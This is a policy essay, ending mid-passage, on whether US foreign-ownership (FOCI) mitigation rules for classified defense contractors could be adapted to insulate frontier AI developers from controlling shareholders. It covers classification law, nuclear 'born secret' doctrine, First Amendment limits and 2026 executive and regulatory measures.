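# Why defense-style ownership insulation may not fit frontier AI companies

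## How does the US insulate classified work from a foreign owner, and what does the design assume?

The United States lets companies with foreign owners do classified work for its government if the owners give up some of the ordinary powers of ownership. Officials call the problem foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), and the legal arrangements that deal with it FOCI mitigation. Under the strictest of these arrangements, a foreign parent still collects dividends from its American subsidiary but can no longer run it or see its classified work.

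Some people who worry about who will control frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) see these rules as a template. If the law can keep a parent company in Rome from steering a radar maker in Virginia, perhaps it could also keep a dominant shareholder or a founder from steering an AI company. Ownership insulation is the general term for legal and organisational limits that stop an owner from using its ownership to direct or see into a protected part of a company. Whether the template fits AI companies depends a good deal on the narrow problem its designers were trying to solve.

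### Secrets, clearances and who decides

Classified information is information that the government has designated, under an executive order or the Atomic Energy Act, as needing protection against disclosure for national security reasons. *Acronyms and Definitions*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), defines three levels by the harm a leak could cause: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Only a US official with written authority can make the initial decision to classify something. A contractor's staff can carry an existing classification over into a new document, for example by marking a report Secret because it paraphrases a Secret specification, but they can't decide on their own to classify something the company invented.

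A company needs a facility clearance before it can see classified information. The clearance is the government's finding that the company itself, rather than a building, is eligible for access up to a given level. Storing classified material on site requires a separate approval. Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government contracting office or a contractor that already holds a clearance must sponsor it, and the work must require the access. The company must also be organized under US law and located on US territory, and its top manager and security officials must hold personal clearances.

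Five agencies can make these decisions: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Defense matters most here. It acts through the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which clears contractors and oversees most FOCI arrangements, including many for other parts of the government.

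Part 117 of Title 32 of the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) defines a company as under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could lead to unauthorised access to classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. The power counts even if nobody has used it, which the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a companion directive for government agencies, states more clearly than Part 117 does. The power can come from shares, a contract or a right to appoint a director. A "foreign interest" means a foreign government, a business organised under foreign law, or any person who is not a US citizen or national.

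DCSA learns about a company's foreign ties mainly from a disclosure form, the SF 328, which the company fills in when it seeks a clearance and again when anything significant changes. The agency then weighs a list of factors together, without a set formula, including the foreign side's record of spying on American targets, the sensitivity of the information and whether a foreign government backs the owner. *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (Brower and Capito, 2025), a guide by two lawyers who advise on these cases, describes DCSA's discretion as broad. If DCSA decides that the company is under FOCI, the company can't get a clearance until it has measures in place that satisfy the agency.

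If a foreign party has power over the company through debt or revenue, those measures are improvised. The company might renegotiate a loan, find other customers or split off the division that does the classified work. For foreign ownership, the US has a standard set of increasingly strict measures.

### The ladder of instruments

There are five levels of mitigation, and the right one depends mostly on how much power the foreign owner holds. The two percentages below are examples from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, not legal thresholds.

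| Instrument | Typical case | What the owner keeps | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A stake too small to elect a director (a British national with 10%) | Shares, votes, dividends | Access to classified information; any post with influence over classified work |
| Security control agreement | A right to a board seat, without control (a Danish corporation with 25%) | The board seat and a say in the business | Access to classified information; a board free of government-approved directors |
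| Special security agreement | Effective ownership or control | Board seats and a direct voice in the business | Access to classified information; a majority on the board |
| Proxy agreement | Effective ownership or control | Legal title, dividends, financial reports, a veto over sale, merger or bankruptcy | Access to classified information; votes; direction of the business |
| Voting trust | Effective ownership or control | The economic benefit and much the same vetoes | Everything lost under a proxy agreement, plus legal title |

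An outside director, whom the two middle agreements require, is a cleared US citizen living in the United States, with no earlier ties to the company or its owner, who sits on the board with the government's approval. A proxy holder meets the same conditions but also votes the owner's shares. (A proxy is an ordinary device of corporate law, by which a shareholder lets somebody else cast a vote. The odd feature of this one is that the shareholder can't simply take it back.)

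The largest increase in insulation comes between the special security agreement and the proxy agreement. Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner is still represented on the board. DCSA's standard board has three outside directors, one or two cleared officers of the company, and one or two uncleared directors who represent the owner. Before the company can handle "proscribed information", which covers Top Secret material and several specially guarded categories such as nuclear weapons data and sensitive intelligence, the government may first have to determine that giving it access is consistent with the national interest. A company under a proxy agreement doesn't face this limit and can compete for any classified contract, because the owner is no longer represented on the board. The voting trust differs from the proxy agreement only in moving legal title to the trustees, and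 DCSA treats the two as substantially identical.

Every arrangement stricter than a board resolution also requires a government security committee. This permanent committee of the company's board is responsible for protecting classified information. Its members are normally the outside directors or proxy holders and any directors who are cleared officers. The company's facility security officer advises the committee and, according to DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, manages day-to-day compliance with the agreement.

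Two written plans cover much of the practical separation between the company and its foreign parent. The technology control plan describes how the company will use badges, escorts and segregated work areas to keep foreign employees and visitors away from information they aren't authorised to see. The electronic communications plan separates the company's email, telephones and networks from the parent's, and includes a diagram showing which networks they share. Other plans cover shared services and buildings, since a cleared company generally can't share an address with its foreign parent.

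### An invented example: the radar company

Suppose Calder Radar, a Virginia company, builds air-defense radars for the US military. It holds a Top Secret facility clearance and earns $50 million a year. Nordhav, a Swedish electronics group, wants to buy all of it.

Calder has to tell DCSA when the talks begin. Its notice names the buyer, identifies the type of transaction and proposes a way to deal with the FOCI. Calder also submits the purchase, loan and shareholder agreements and an updated SF 328. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body that reviews foreign acquisitions, may examine the purchase at the same time in a separate process with its own deadlines.

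Nordhav will own all of Calder, so the two least restrictive arrangements are unavailable. It would prefer a special security agreement, which would let it keep a couple of directors on Calder's board. But Calder's newest radar relies on Top Secret data about enemy aircraft, so a special security agreement could require a national interest determination. Nordhav doesn't want to risk Calder losing its best programme, so it accepts a proxy agreement.

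The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), a manual for the department's own officials, directs DCSA (under its former name) to invalidate a company's clearance if a foreign purchase closes without an acceptable agreement in place. Calder could not then bid on new classified contracts until it submitted an acceptable plan and accepted interim measures. It could continue existing classified work only if the contracting agency agreed.

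The parties use DCSA's template, the *Proxy Agreement*. Nordhav chooses the first three proxy holders, say a retired admiral, a former finance chief of an aerospace firm and a former laboratory director who is a physicist. None of them has worked for or done business with either company. Once DCSA approves all three, they join Calder's board and can appoint and remove the other directors at their discretion. Nordhav, Calder, the proxy holders and the Department of Defense all sign the agreement, which has no effect until the department signs. DCSA must also approve the supplementary plans before it considers the arrangement final.

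In the first year, Calder earns its $50 million and the board declares a $30 million dividend, all of which goes to Nordhav in Stockholm. Nordhav also receives Calder's financial reports and can submit written questions about them. Nordhav's chief engineer then asks to visit and see how the new radar distinguishes a small aircraft from background clutter. The request goes to a designated proxy holder, who can refuse it, and even an approved visit gives no right to see classified material. Nordhav's chief executive thinks Calder should leave military work and build weather radars. The chief executive can suggest this at the annual meeting between owner and proxy holders, for which DCSA has approved the agenda in advance, but the suggestion is not binding. If the pressure continues and the proxy holders conclude that it is an attempt at control, they must report it to DCSA.

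Nordhav has kept the profits but lost both access and the power to direct the company, which is the purpose of the arrangement. The rule's term for such an owner is "beneficiary".

The word slightly understates Nordhav's rights, because Nordhav keeps its ability to exit. The proxy holders can't sell the business, merge it or put it into bankruptcy without Nordhav's written approval. Nordhav can also ask them in writing to authorise such a step, and it can sell its shares after telling DCSA. But the word overstates Nordhav's financial rights, because Nordhav is entitled to dividends only when the board declares them, and it doesn't choose the board. The proxy holders must use their best efforts to protect its legitimate economic interests, but the template defines best efforts so that the US national interest comes first. The Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, acknowledged in *Partnering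 With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018) that these boards have to "serve multiple masters", and warned that a board composed entirely of security experts might enforce the agreement to the letter while the business failed.

If that happened to Calder, Nordhav would have few remedies. It can remove a proxy holder only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct or, with DCSA's permission, for breaking the agreement. When a seat is vacant, the remaining proxy holders nominate the successor. Nordhav can veto the first two nominees, but a third veto fails unless Nordhav appeals to DCSA with reasonable cause. Brower and Capito add that a director whom the parent tries to push out may complain to the government that the parent is trying to assert improper control, a hazard that doesn't appear in the text of any agreement.

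Companies accept these terms. For example, Leonardo DRS, a US defense contractor with an Italian majority stockholder, keeps its clearances under an amended proxy agreement that took effect on March 1, 2025.

### What the design takes for granted

The arrangement makes sense for a company like Calder, but it depends on several facts about Calder that may not hold for every company one might want to insulate. The rule doesn't list these assumptions, but one can infer them from how it works.

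1. A classified contract starts the process. The trigger, meaning the legal fact that brings a company under the rules, is a need for access to classified information, and the government can end a clearance once the need is gone. A company that does important or dangerous work without government secrets never meets the FOCI test at all, whoever owns it. (A rule that the Department of Defense proposed in May 2026 would extend FOCI disclosure to many contractors doing unclassified work, according to the law firm Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026).)

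2. People can fence off the secret work. A classified contract comes with a specification that identifies which elements of information need protection, so everyone knows what belongs inside the perimeter: the people, premises, networks and decisions that the arrangement protects from the owner. Segregated work areas and separate email servers make sense only once somebody has drawn that line. Brower and Capito even advise foreign investors to consider moving the classified business into a subsidiary of its own, so that the restrictions cover as little of the company as possible. They add that this may work only if the subsidiary can largely support itself, so the fence has an economic side as well as a physical one.

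3. The government is a customer with leverage. For a serious breach, the template proxy agreement lets the government move the company's classified contracts to a competitor at the company's expense, or cancel them, revoke the clearance, and bar the company from all federal contracts. Criminal law stands behind this for offences such as leaking classified information. But the everyday reason to comply is that the company wants the work. Calder would be finished without it. A company that earned nearly all its money elsewhere could weigh the cost of obedience against the value of the contracts and walk away.

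4. Conditions change slowly enough for periodic review. The security committee meets quarterly, DCSA reviews the arrangement at least once a year, and the standard agreement runs for five years. Where another agency has to concur in a national interest determination, it gets 30 days to answer and can take longer if it needs more information. The design isn't rigid, to be fair. DCSA can amend the supplementary plans without reopening the whole agreement, and the Department of Defense can impose a new safeguard whenever it thinks one necessary. Still, the calendar suits a product that takes years to develop and then stays in service for a long time.

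5. The feared controller is foreign. A controller is whoever is able to direct a company, through votes, board appointments, office, money or essential supplies. The FOCI test covers most of those routes, which makes it a fairly sophisticated account of how control works, but it applies only when a foreign interest is at the other end. If an American citizen bought Calder outright and with purely American money, that owner could pick the whole board and tell it to build weather radars, and there would be no FOCI to mitigate.

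6. The US government is the trusted overseer. DCSA approves the proxy holders, can read the minutes of their meetings and receives their reports of suspected violations. The parties refer any question about what the agreement means to DCSA, with the Department of Defense as final arbiter. That is reasonable when the purpose is to protect the government's own secrets from somebody else. It also means that a proxy holder who believed the department itself was misusing the company would have to take the complaint, under the agreement, to the department.

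## Can the government classify an AI model that a private company built?

The FOCI rules apply only to companies that need access to classified information, so one way to bring a frontier AI developer under them would be to classify its model. Every engineer who handled the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would then need a personal clearance, the company would need a facility clearance, and DCSA would examine the company's ownership.

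Under current law, the government generally can't classify a model that a company built with its own money, however dangerous it is. Nuclear weapons data is the main exception. Congress could pass a broader law, but parts of it would probably conflict with the First Amendment.

### The government must own, commission or control the information

President Obama signed Executive Order 13526 in December 2009, and the federal rules for contractors still cite it as the basis for classifying national security information. Section 1.1 sets four conditions for classifying something for the first time, all of which must hold:

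1. Authority: an official with original classification authority makes the decision.
2. Ownership: the information is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government.
3. Subject: the information falls under a heading on the order's list, which includes weapons systems, cryptology, vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
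4. Damage: the official concludes that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

| Condition | Weights trained with private money | Training methods | Copy fine-tuned for an agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Easy to meet | Easy to meet | Easy to meet |
| Ownership | Fails | Fails, unless the government paid for the research | Holds for that copy |
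| Subject | Holds for a model with serious cyber or weapons skills | Doubtful for general methods | Holds if the training data came from classified work |
| Damage | Plausible | Plausible, though harder to describe | Plausible |

Suppose a company raises $5 billion from investors, trains a model and discovers that the model can plan attacks on power grids. An official could easily find the right heading on the list and describe the damage a leak would cause. But the government doesn't own the model's weights, didn't make them and didn't pay anyone to make them.

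The remaining criterion, "control", looks like the easiest to meet, but an agency probably doesn't meet it just by testing a model before release or having the power to forbid its export. The order defines control as the power of the agency that originates information, or its successor, to regulate access to that information. An agency that receives a copy of somebody else's weights hasn't originated them.

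Training methods run into the same problem, and sometimes into another. The order prohibits officials from classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security, and a more efficient way to train any large model arguably fits that description. A research contract would change the analysis, because the company would then be producing the method for the government. (A company that does both private and government research could have a hard time working out which of its methods came from where.)

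An agency can classify a copy of a model that a company fine-tunes for it, which means training the existing model further on narrower data. If an intelligence agency pays for fine-tuning on 10,000 classified reports, for example, the company produces the copy for the government, and a user might be able to extract passages of the reports from it. The copy would normally run on a classified network. The agency can classify both the finished copy and the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. But it gets no claim over the original weights that remain on the company's own servers, even though those same weights supply nearly all of the copy's abilities.

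The government can also classify what it learns about a model. If its own experts test a model's hacking skills, the results are government information. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models already relies on a classified threshold for cyber capabilities. Company staff who need to see this kind of information need clearances, and the company may then need a facility clearance and a FOCI review. But these protections would cover only the government's findings and the few people who discuss them. A dominant shareholder could still decide what the company trains, what it releases and who gets access.

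A president could remove the ownership condition by rewriting the executive order, but the order mainly tells executive branch officials how to handle government information. A private engineer's duty to keep a secret comes from a contract, the nondisclosure agreement that people sign to get a clearance, or a criminal statute. If the engineer has signed no such agreement and no statute applies, classifying the engineer's work creates little obligation. The government could satisfy the condition by buying the model, or by taking it and paying compensation, but then it would own the model and wouldn't need to insulate it from a private owner.

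### Nuclear weapons data is secret from creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information regardless of who owns it. It defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Such data is restricted even if nobody has marked it as secret, a rule known as the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the doctrine applies even to someone who works out the information independently, without access to government secrets. A person who communicates restricted data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that somebody will use it to do so, can go to prison. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person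 who is about to violate the Act.

The government has rarely used this power on original private work. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) first reported only one case, a uranium enrichment process called SILEX, but later corrected itself. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed classification at the Department of Energy, recalled another case involving a technology that resembled a known method of separating isotopes with lasers. Bryan Siebert, who had also held that job, remembered that officials in the early 1970s considered some laser fusion technology from a company called KMS Fusion to be classified.

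In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice instructing anyone working on isotope separation to notify the commission once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could tell them what to classify and report.

For AI, the Act matters because a model could output restricted data. Zhang and Henderson argue that instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well count, even if the model pieced them together from public sources. They also distinguish between ways of releasing a model. If a developer publishes the weights and users can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, the weights themselves might be born secret. If the developer keeps the weights and can block such answers, perhaps only the outputs are. The developer couldn't easily plead ignorance either, since several companies have warned publicly that their models might soon pose nuclear risks. (Anthropic did so in October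 2024.)

Zhang and Henderson's reading seems plausible for a model that has memorised a secret, but less so for one that could work the secret out. They write that the government classified the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. Phillips presumably could have drawn the design again. A model that can derive a bomb design from textbook physics is in some ways more like Phillips than his paper, though unlike him it can be copied. Zhang and Henderson leave open the question of systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets through autonomous research.

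If officials did treat a set of weights as restricted data, the company would need clearances to work on its own product, and the foreign ownership rules would follow. But this would be a strange basis for insulating an AI company. The rules would depend on whether the model contained too much information about plutonium, which has little to do with why people worry about a single owner controlling it. A developer could also try to escape the rules by removing nuclear information from the training data. And the Act offers nothing comparable for models that are dangerous because they can hack, design pathogens or automate research.

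### Patent secrecy needs a patent application

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions outside nuclear technology, including those in which the government has no property interest. The patent office shows potentially sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it for as long as the agency says the national interest requires. The inventor can claim compensation, and anyone who knowingly violates the order risks up to two years in prison.

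A secrecy order under the Act starts with a patent application. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works. A frontier AI developer that wants to keep its training methods from competitors has good reason to rely on trade secrets instead. The Act also requires a licence to seek a foreign patent on an invention made in the United States, but a company that files no patent applications doesn't need one. Patents are a poor fit for model weights, since they protect an invention that the applicant describes, not a particular file of numbers. Even if the government issued a secrecy order, it would only restrict disclosure of the invention and would leave the company's shareholders with all of their power.

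### Could Congress classify AI research?

Congress could write a law for AI similar to the Atomic Energy Act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require laws of roughly this kind, because it calls for legal prohibitions on research toward AI far smarter than humans. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether American courts would allow the government to classify such research.

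Mark and Scher's main worry is prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication. Courts presume that prior restraint is unconstitutional and are more hostile to it than to punishment after publication. They argue that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A general appeal to national security wouldn't be enough.

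A judge might find that a working method of breaking the encryption banks use meets that test. A better training algorithm is a harder case. Before it caused harm, somebody would have to build a model with it, the model would have to turn out to be dangerous, and somebody would have to misuse it or lose control of it. Even if the government believes all of that will happen, it may have trouble calling the harm immediate.

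The best precedent for the government is *United States v. The Progressive*, a 1979 case in which a court stopped a private writer from publishing technical information that the government never gave him. Howard Morland, a journalist, used interviews and public sources to piece together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to print it. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. It conceded that much of the science was public but argued that Morland had combined the ideas in a way that nobody had disclosed before. The judge, with some apprehension, ordered the magazine not to publish.

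The precedent is fairly weak, however. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar material, before an appeals court could review the ruling. FAS adds that disputes like Morland's concerned information the government had already generated and classified, not new inventions. A new AI algorithm would be closer to SILEX, but the SILEX decision produced no First Amendment ruling.

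*Bernstein v. United States Department of State* supports the other side. In the 1990s, the government treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it, including by posting it online. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project, and a federal district court held that its source code was speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint on that speech. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued a replacement, so the panel's ruling is not binding precedent. Two other appeals courts have since treated code as partly expressive and partly functional, and allowed more regulation of the functional part.

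Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms for training and running models, but not the weights. People write algorithms in a readable language and discuss them with one another. Weights are a vast list of numbers that instruct a machine, which makes them more like object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The Ninth Circuit panel did not extend First Amendment protection to object code.

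The line between function and expression may not be so clean. A language model's function is to produce language, so a critic can say that its functional and expressive parts are the same. Mark and Scher anticipate this objection and answer that engineers don't discuss weights parameter by parameter. However, some researchers study small groups of weights to learn how a model works, and publish their findings. The comparison with object code also relies on an opinion that the court withdrew. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the status of weights unclear and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime regardless.

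If Mark and Scher are right, a classification law would be easiest to defend in court when it covered weights and hardest when it covered ideas. That is fairly convenient for anyone trying to insulate a company from its owner, because the owner would need the weights to run the model. It is a problem for proposals like the one by Scher and colleagues, which depend on stopping research into algorithms.

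Two further points favor the government. Mark and Scher think courts may give commercial research less protection than academic work. And prior restraint doctrine protects people who want to publish, whereas frontier developers mostly want to keep their weights and methods secret, so a challenge is more likely to come from a university researcher, a departing employee or a company that releases its weights openly. But Mark and Scher argue that agencies would need new authority from Congress for a scheme this large, and that ordinary rulemaking might then be too slow to keep up with the technology.

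### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A real case has since tested how far the government can get without such a law. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

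*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency. One of the story's two anonymous sources said Anthropic paused in October. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), VandeHei also reports the request but is unsure whether every company complied. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinates closely with it.

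The public record doesn't show whether anyone invoked a classification authority. The companies' statement names none. According to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hale, 2026), the NSA's December 2 announcement describes companies that engaged with the government to "responsibly disclose" their discoveries, which is the ordinary language of voluntary reporting. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, appealed to cooperation and to commitments the companies had made in a "White House Accord". VandeHei compares the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models, some of which the administration has rejected or pulled back, to "a secret regulatory regime", but cites no statute as its basis.

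The NSA could certainly classify its own analysis of what the companies sent. The findings themselves look like private information under Executive Order 13526, unless the government paid for the tests under a contract. But Section 798 of the federal criminal code might still cover them. It punishes the disclosure of classified information about U.S. codes and ciphers, and it defines "classified" as whatever an agency has specifically designated for restricted distribution on national security grounds. The definition doesn't mention who owns the information. A government lawyer might argue that the law covers a flaw in a cipher used by federal agencies. That would be an aggressive reading for mathematics that a company discovered on its own, and the companies' statement and the Reuters and Axios reports don't mention this argument.

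Voluntary secrecy can work for a while. Mark and Scher recount how the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues withheld nuclear papers in 1940. One of the withheld results showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Congress wrote nuclear secrecy into law only after the war. The AI companies may have less time. One of the Reuters sources cites estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds.

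The Reuters sources say the NSA is now considering more formal rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at significant findings, much as the Atomic Energy Commission wanted for isotope separation in 1972. One source warned that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Reuters couldn't determine whether the NSA intends these as formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them.

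Even a clearance requirement might not change the ownership of these companies. A personal clearance concerns one employee's trustworthiness, while FOCI review begins when the company needs a facility clearance. If the NSA cleared 20 cryptographers at a company that didn't need a facility clearance, the company's controllers could still choose its directors, dismiss the cryptographers and decide what to train next.

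## What could bring an AI company under insulation rules if classification does not?

A classified contract will rarely bring a frontier AI developer under the FOCI rules, so anyone who wants to insulate one needs a different trigger. Recent law and events offer four candidates: a large unclassified defense contract, an official finding that a model is dangerous, an export-control order addressed to one company, and a law that applies to developers above a certain size. (A licence could also do the job, as it does for nuclear reactors, but the United States doesn't license AI models.)

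To compare them, suppose an invented company, Pellham AI, trains general-purpose models in Seattle. Its American founder holds 60% of the votes. A Canadian pension fund holds 12% and can name one director, who is Canadian. Pellham does no classified work, so DCSA has never looked at the founder or the fund.

### A defense contract

Section 847 of the defense authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 requires many defense contractors to disclose their owners even if their work is unclassified. The Department of Defense took more than six years to propose a procurement rule to implement this requirement. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026) on May 7, 2026, covers any company that holds or seeks a defense contract or subcontract worth more than $5 million.

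Such a company would file an SF 328 disclosure form for DCSA to review. Contracting officers couldn't award, modify or extend a covered contract unless DCSA's database listed the company as eligible.

The proposal also adapts the FOCI test. An uncleared company has no classified information to leak, so the test would be whether a foreign interest could direct the company in a way that endangers national security or compromises "sensitive data, systems, or processes". Power to harm the company's performance of the contract would also count. This wording suits an AI company fairly well, since model weights are easy to describe as sensitive data.

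The department estimates that the rule would affect 37,740 entities. It began with 3,774, the average number of companies per year that won awards above $5 million in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, and multiplied that by an assumed two bidders per award and five subcontractors per bidder. The result is fairly rough, because a subcontractor that works for four large contractors may appear in it four times, and the multiplication seems to leave out the bidders themselves. More importantly for AI, the department excluded companies that sell to it only through commercial purchasing procedures, because it couldn't predict how many of them the rule would reach.

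Those companies would be largely exempt. The rule wouldn't apply to commercial products and services unless a "designated senior DoD official" determined that a contract posed a risk to national security, or a risk of compromise, because of sensitive data, systems or processes. The department hadn't chosen that official when it published the proposal. *DOD Proposes Expanding FOCI Requirements to Cover Unclassified Contracts* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that the proposal also gives no criteria for these decisions or procedure for announcing them, and leaves open whether a seller would get advance notice or could appeal.

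Suppose the Pentagon buys 20,000 subscriptions to Pellham's ordinary chatbot at $40 a month. Over a year that comes to $9.6 million, well above the threshold. But Pellham sells the same subscription to banks and universities, which makes it a commercial service, so the rule wouldn't apply unless the official intervened. If five offices each bought 4,000 subscriptions under separate contracts, each contract would be worth $1.92 million, which is below the threshold, and even the official couldn't apply the rule to them.

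A custom product is more likely to trigger the rule. If the Pentagon used its ordinary purchasing procedures to pay Pellham $30 million for a model that plans supply convoys, Pellham would have to disclose its owners, and no override would be needed. However, under federal purchasing rules, a commercial product remains commercial after modifications of a kind the seller customarily offers to the public. Pellham could argue that the convoy model is another example of the fine-tuning it does for hundreds of corporate customers.

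Pellham might also come under the rules as a subcontractor. Suppose a large defense contractor pays Pellham $6 million for access to its model and builds the model into a logistics system. The proposed contract clause would require the contractor to include the same terms in every subcontract above $5 million, and the clause doesn't repeat the commercial exemption. The exemption does appear in the rule's policy section, so Pellham would probably be exempt, but a cautious contractor might demand the SF 328 anyway.

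If the official overrode the exemption for Pellham's subscriptions, DCSA would examine the pension fund's stake and its director. The department could then ask for mitigation, which Pellham would have to accept when it received the contract and complete within 90 days. Cooley's *DoD Targets Foreign Ownership Disclosure in Proposed DFARS Rule* (2026) infers that a company could win a contract while still under FOCI and mitigate it afterwards. The clearance process is stricter because it requires mitigation first.

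This trigger does cover ownership, which makes it the closest of the four to the defense model. The department gives a good reason to extend it to commercial sellers, which is that the risk comes from who owns the company, not what it sells. But the rule covers only foreign ownership, so DCSA would have no basis to object to the founder's 60%. Pellham could also avoid the process by declining to sell to the Pentagon.

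The rule isn't in force. The comment period closed on July 6, 2026, with 36 comments, and the department doesn't appear to have issued a final version as of early December.

### A finding that a model is dangerous

People worry about who controls an AI company mainly because of what its models can do, so a trigger based on capability seems more natural than one based on sales. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created something like this for hacking. It directed several agencies to develop a classified process for testing AI models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA designates these models after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency and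 others.

The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government would choose together. That limited release could come well before the public one. The government would have to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property while it had access to the model.

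A designation has almost no legal consequences on paper. The order disclaims any authority to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. If the NSA designated Pellham's next model and Pellham refused to hand it over, the order would provide no penalty. Ropes & Gray (2026) call the framework voluntary in form, but point to the institutions it builds, above all the NSA's classified benchmarks and the pre-release review window. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, and suggests the order could become the foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

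The agencies had 60 days to set up the testing process and the framework, a deadline that Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) puts at August 1. The framework's text doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders have to infer its contents from what companies and officials have said. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which worked with the government while officials were developing the order's approach. At the end of June, with the framework still unfinished, the company committed to give officials early access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. Anthropic also promised staff to work alongside the testers, a "significant" allocation of computing power, prompt notice of serious misuse,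 and advance copies of its reports on attackers.

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay mention a "White House Accord", which suggests that companies have since agreed to something more formal. The Accord may or may not be the framework. If VandeHei is right that the administration has rejected some unreleased models, participation is probably less optional than the order implies.

The designation has a big advantage as a trigger for ownership rules because it depends on the model's abilities, regardless of who the customer is. Pellham could refuse every government contract and still build a covered frontier model. But the test covers only cyber capabilities, so the designation would miss a model that could design pathogens or automate AI research but was mediocre at hacking. It might also miss a model that nobody submitted for testing, at least until the NSA could get access as an ordinary customer.

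A classified threshold would also be a much worse basis for taking away someone's votes than for deciding which models to test for a month. Secrecy is reasonable for testing, since publishing the threshold might show attackers what the government considers dangerous. But Pellham's founder would want to know exactly why the law applied and to dispute it before a judge, and the government couldn't fully describe its test in open court.

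Nobody has to solve that problem yet, because the designation has no effect on ownership. The day after the NSA designated Pellham's model, the founder could still fire the safety team, and the pension fund would keep its director.

### An export-control letter

The order's disclaimer limits only the section in which it appears, so it does not restrict agencies' other legal powers. The government used one of those powers ten days after the order.

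On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On June 12, the company received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

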